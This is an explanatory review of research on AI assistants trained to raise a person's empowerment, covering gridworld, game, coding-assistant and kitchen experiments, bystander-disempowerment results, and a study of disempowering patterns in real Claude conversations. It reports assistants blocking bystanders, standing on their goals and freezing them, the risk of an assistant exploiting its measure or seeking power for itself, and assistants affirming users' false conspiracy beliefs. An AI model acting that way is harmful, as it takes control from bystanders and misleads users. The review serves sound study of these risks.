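Researchers have been training assistants to raise a person's empowerment since at least 2020. These assistants push boxes around a grid, help a person steer in a game or complete lines of code. The experiments test whether raising the measure of empowerment helps the person, and a recent one also tests how this affects other people nearby. None of them tests whether a capable AI with this objective would refrain from gaining power, because the assistants have no off switch to disable and no resources to build up.

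### Boxes, a lunar lander and a kitchen

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) began with a simulated person on a small grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. One version guessed the goal from the person's movements, and another raised the person's empowerment. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the guessing assistant always succeeded when it had only two goals to consider and one was right, taking 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from its list, and 50% of the time when it considered every square. The empowering assistant succeeded in all 100 trials but took 4.8 steps on average.

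The guessing assistant failed when it moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed where it was. Keeping options open is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and it did so here, but it added about two steps.

The same researchers tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but wasn't given the flags' location. Twenty people made 50 attempts with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also earned a bonus for empowerment. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the other. The empowerment copilot flew more slowly and steadily, which made steering easier.

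The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, which takes too long to calculate during play. The program simulated ten random flights from the craft's current state and measured how much their end points varied. This measure depends on where the craft could go, not on who is steering it. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps every landing site within reach but doesn't help a player who wants to land.

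A more accurate measure wouldn't necessarily remove this problem, because people often want to do things that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one.

In their experiments, Myers and colleagues replaced the random simulations with learned predictions. Their program makes two forecasts, one that uses the person's present action and one that doesn't. The assistant gets a reward when the first forecast gives what happens a higher probability than the second, because this means the person's action made a difference. On a grid with two blocks, this method did about as well as the 2020 method, though it took longer to learn. With more blocks, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random,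 while the new one still helped.

They also tried Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The scores in three kitchens were as follows.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the cook's reward | The 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
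| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed the cook's lead by adding another, even though a different pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker. These results are encouraging, but the simulated cook never got annoyed or changed its mind. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the empowerment measure.

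### An assistant that finishes predictable code

Empowerment is harder to calculate for language, because the number of possible texts is enormous. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, found a shortcut for programming assistants, which suggest code as a person types. They treat the programmer's next piece of text as the action and the later text as the future. The information that the first carries about the second can't exceed the information in the first:

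I(next text; later text) ≤ H(next text)

H is the entropy of the next text, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. Writing something anyone could have guessed gives the programmer little influence over the rest of the program. An assistant can therefore write the predictable parts without much reducing the programmer's influence, and leave the real choices to them.

To find the predictable parts, Ellis and colleagues take a finished program, cut it at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation was. A continuation with a total probability of p counts as −log₂ p bits, so the count rises as the continuation gets longer and less likely as a whole. They keep the longest stretch that stays below a threshold, and train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. Their simulations used a threshold of 0.32 bits, which means the stretch must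 have a total probability above 80%. The method needs no ratings from people, and another language model, rather than people, wrote the 4,138 solutions in the training data.

The inequality supports only half of the idea, because predictable text must carry little information about what follows, but unpredictable text may carry little too. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name is hard to predict but usually makes no difference to what the program does. The assistant will leave that choice to the programmer along with the important ones. The reverse problem arises when a person badly wants to skip something they nearly always do. The assistant will suggest doing it as usual, and the person has to notice that the suggestion is wrong this time.

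Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. The model accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. Across six pairings of an assistant with a simulated programmer, the empowerment method solved between 1.1 and 2.5 times as many problems as the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues claim an average gain of 192% in the abstract, but in the detailed results only one pairing comes close to that. Its success rate rose from 9.7% with a baseline assistant, trained to write the next 20 tokens whatever they were, to 28.2% with the empowerment method. The six gains over this baseline average about 107%.

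Eighteen people then tried two assistants in a double-blind study. Each person worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Both assistants used the same small language model. One had the empowerment training, with a looser threshold of 4 bits, and the other had no extra training but stopped after 20 tokens. A 4-bit threshold allows text with a total probability as low as 1 in 16, which is about 79% per token if spread evenly over a dozen tokens.

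| | With empowerment training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the other assistant. They seem to have liked that it interrupted them less and left them less to clean up.

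The study shows a preference, but Ellis and colleagues didn't measure how much control the participants had or report how many solved the problem. Some of the preference might also be due to the suggestions being shorter and less frequent, which doesn't depend on the theory. Brevity alone didn't explain the simulated results, though. An untrained assistant that stopped after ten tokens had more of its suggestions accepted in three of the six pairings, but it solved fewer problems in all six.

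Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an assistant to empower *itself* would create a general power-seeking agent. They say their method doesn't pose this risk because it is about collaboration. That is plausible when the assistant can only suggest text that the user is free to reject.

### When helping one person costs another

Each of these assistants had only one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that earlier research on assistants that don't infer goals either paired an assistant with one person or treated the other people as adversaries. They include in this research a study by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), who trained an assistant to maximize the number of choices open to another agent. Real assistants often work among people they don't serve. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the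 few good meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to meet. Yang and colleagues call such people *bystanders* and ask whether an assistant that raises its user's empowerment lowers theirs.

They use effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave. Suppose a bystander chooses at random among five actions: stepping in one of four directions or standing still. On open floor, each action leads to a different square, so the bystander's position after one step carries 2.3 bits of information about the choice. With boxes on two sides, three of the five actions leave the bystander on the same square, and the figure falls to 1.4 bits. With boxes on all four sides, it is zero.

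Yang and colleagues add up this quantity over an episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. They then compare the bystander's total under the trained assistant with the total under a *reference policy*, which is some other way the assistant might have behaved in the same surroundings:

disempowerment = bystander's total under the reference policy − bystander's total under the trained assistant

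A positive result means the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. This comparison can show whether an AI left someone worse off, which the correlations in Harris and simonsdsuo's gridworld couldn't. But the result depends on the reference policy, which in these experiments was an assistant that chose its actions at random. A random assistant may free a trapped bystander by accident or get in the way, so it isn't equivalent to having no assistant.

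The measurement also departs from the definition. To estimate empowerment, the program tries each possible first move many times and records where the person is three steps later. During these trials, everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. The estimate therefore reflects how the trained assistant has arranged the boxes, but not how it would react to what the bystander does next. An assistant that always stepped into the bystander's path could look less harmful than it was.

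#### When the losses add up

Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which the bystander must lose. It concerns *tradeoff actions*, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference policy. Three numbers matter. The first, η, is how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, with later actions counting for less. The second, δ, is the least that each one costs the bystander. The third, ε, is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

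ηδ > ε

For instance, if the assistant takes four extra tradeoff actions, and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each but gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, the bystander loses at least half a bit overall. In one common kind of tradeoff action, the assistant benefits the user by closing a passage that the bystander needs.

Adding up the costs of an assistant's actions counts some losses more than once, because each action's cost already includes its future consequences. Suppose an assistant blocks the bystander at every step, each block costs one bit at the next step, and the reference assistant never blocks. With a discount rate of 0.9, the bystander loses 9 bits in total. But the theorem assigns a cost of 9 bits to every block and counts the equivalent of ten blocks, for a total of 90 bits. In the proof, ε covers every remaining difference between the two assistants, including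 this double counting. Read that way, the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that the bystander loses if the losses exceed the gains. It does make clear that an opportunity to harm the bystander isn't enough for a loss, since the assistant also has to take it.

#### How often it happens

To find out how often assistants take it, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds. Each is a 5×5 grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each follow the shortest path to a goal, and when they reach it, a new one appears elsewhere. Neither can walk through a box, and the user starts where boxes can trap them.

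The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. In every layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant's reward depended on how the bystander fared. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
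|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The overall range is 27% to 96%, but the top figure comes from the assistant that infers goals. The empowering assistant's range is 27% to 56%. The difference between the objectives could be due to chance with the two weaker kinds of assistant, but it is far too large for that with the two stronger kinds. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the harm must depend on the assistant's objective as well as its surroundings.

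These percentages count any loss, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or harm a bystander would disempower the bystander in half the layouts, so the rates near 50% show that harm is common but not that it is the usual result. In the bottom two rows, the empowering assistant left most bystanders at least as well off as a random assistant would have. The rates also come from worlds that the researchers designed to expose the problem, in which three parties share 25 squares.

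Giving an assistant more abilities sometimes reduced harm. For the empowering assistant, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer needed a body and could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that it then had more ways to help the user, so it was less likely to pick one that hurt the bystander. An assistant without a body also can't block a corridor by standing in it.

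The power to freeze people had opposite effects under the two objectives. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, probably because those movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculation assumes the bystander moves at random and so already accounts for interference. The difference may therefore be due more to the calculation than to the objective, and an empowering assistant with a better model of the bystander might find freezing useful. The random reference assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it easier to beat in this row.

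#### What the assistants did

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to reach it. Only the empowering assistant did this, since an assistant with a particular goal has to go elsewhere to pursue it. In another layout, in some training runs, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

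In a third case, the assistant didn't interfere with the bystander, who started in a corner behind a box. The assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have benefited the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would eventually have moved the box by accident, but the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. Using a random assistant as the reference policy therefore assumes an answer to the moral question of whether an assistant wrongs people by failing to help them.

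In all these cases, there was not enough control for both humans. The assistant used the bystander's goal square and the gap between the boxes only to serve its user. An AI that perfectly protected one person's power could still take power from everybody else in the same way.

### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could reach a goal. An assistant that raised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. They then trained an assistant to raise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment.

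The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment compared with the old one in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all the layouts, the bystander collected significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

A user might reasonably object to an assistant that serves strangers to the user's detriment, and buyers may not choose one. But some of the user's earlier reward came from blocking another person, and few people think they are entitled to that. In one layout that the researchers describe in detail, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one, so the user benefited less but was not harmed.

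Yang and colleagues also didn't test an objective with an aversion to inequality, such as the one Heitzig and Potham propose, which would give more weight to whichever person had fewer options instead of weighting everyone equally. They note that their approach is limited in practice because the assistant has to know what actions a bystander can take to count that person's empowerment, and in a busy place it would need to know this about everyone.

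### Disempowerment in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of whether the assistants people already use leave them with less control, which gridworlds can't show. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. Language models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read them. In a validation test, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

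Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment quite differently from the formal measures. In their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They say explicitly that this concerns outcomes, not capacities. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment, and the draft misstates their view. They could still have written their own comment, so their POWER and empowerment are unchanged, but they count as disempowered under this definition. Goal-attainment power is closer to this definition because it depends on how people actually behave. If the person would send the faulty draft, their chance of getting their view across has dropped.

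A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values also isn't situationally disempowered, though they would have little power by every formal measure. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation isn't disempowered either, but they might have lost some power in Oberman's model, which counts only what people can guarantee without relying on an adviser.

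Conversations rarely reveal what people truly value, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe form was a risk of distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirmed a user's theory that neighbours and officials were conspiring against them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

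The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending an AI-drafted message they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so. They are also approximate, because the classifiers make mistakes.

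Rates were higher in conversations where users seemed dependent on the assistant or treated it as an authority. This fits the worry that reliance makes people easier to steer, but doesn't prove it, because people in a crisis may both rely more on an assistant and make worse decisions. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow one person's reliance as it grew.

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the assistant itself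 may have changed, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Their ratings were lower than average when they had acted against their values. People's approval is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant has empowered them, which is a reason for caution about the programmers' preferences in the study by Ellis and colleagues.

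Approval matters because many developers use it in training. They train a *preference model* to predict which responses people will like, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to help write 360 prompts meant to tempt an assistant into a disempowering reply, and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much, even though Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A developer who wanted fewer such replies would have to train for that directly.
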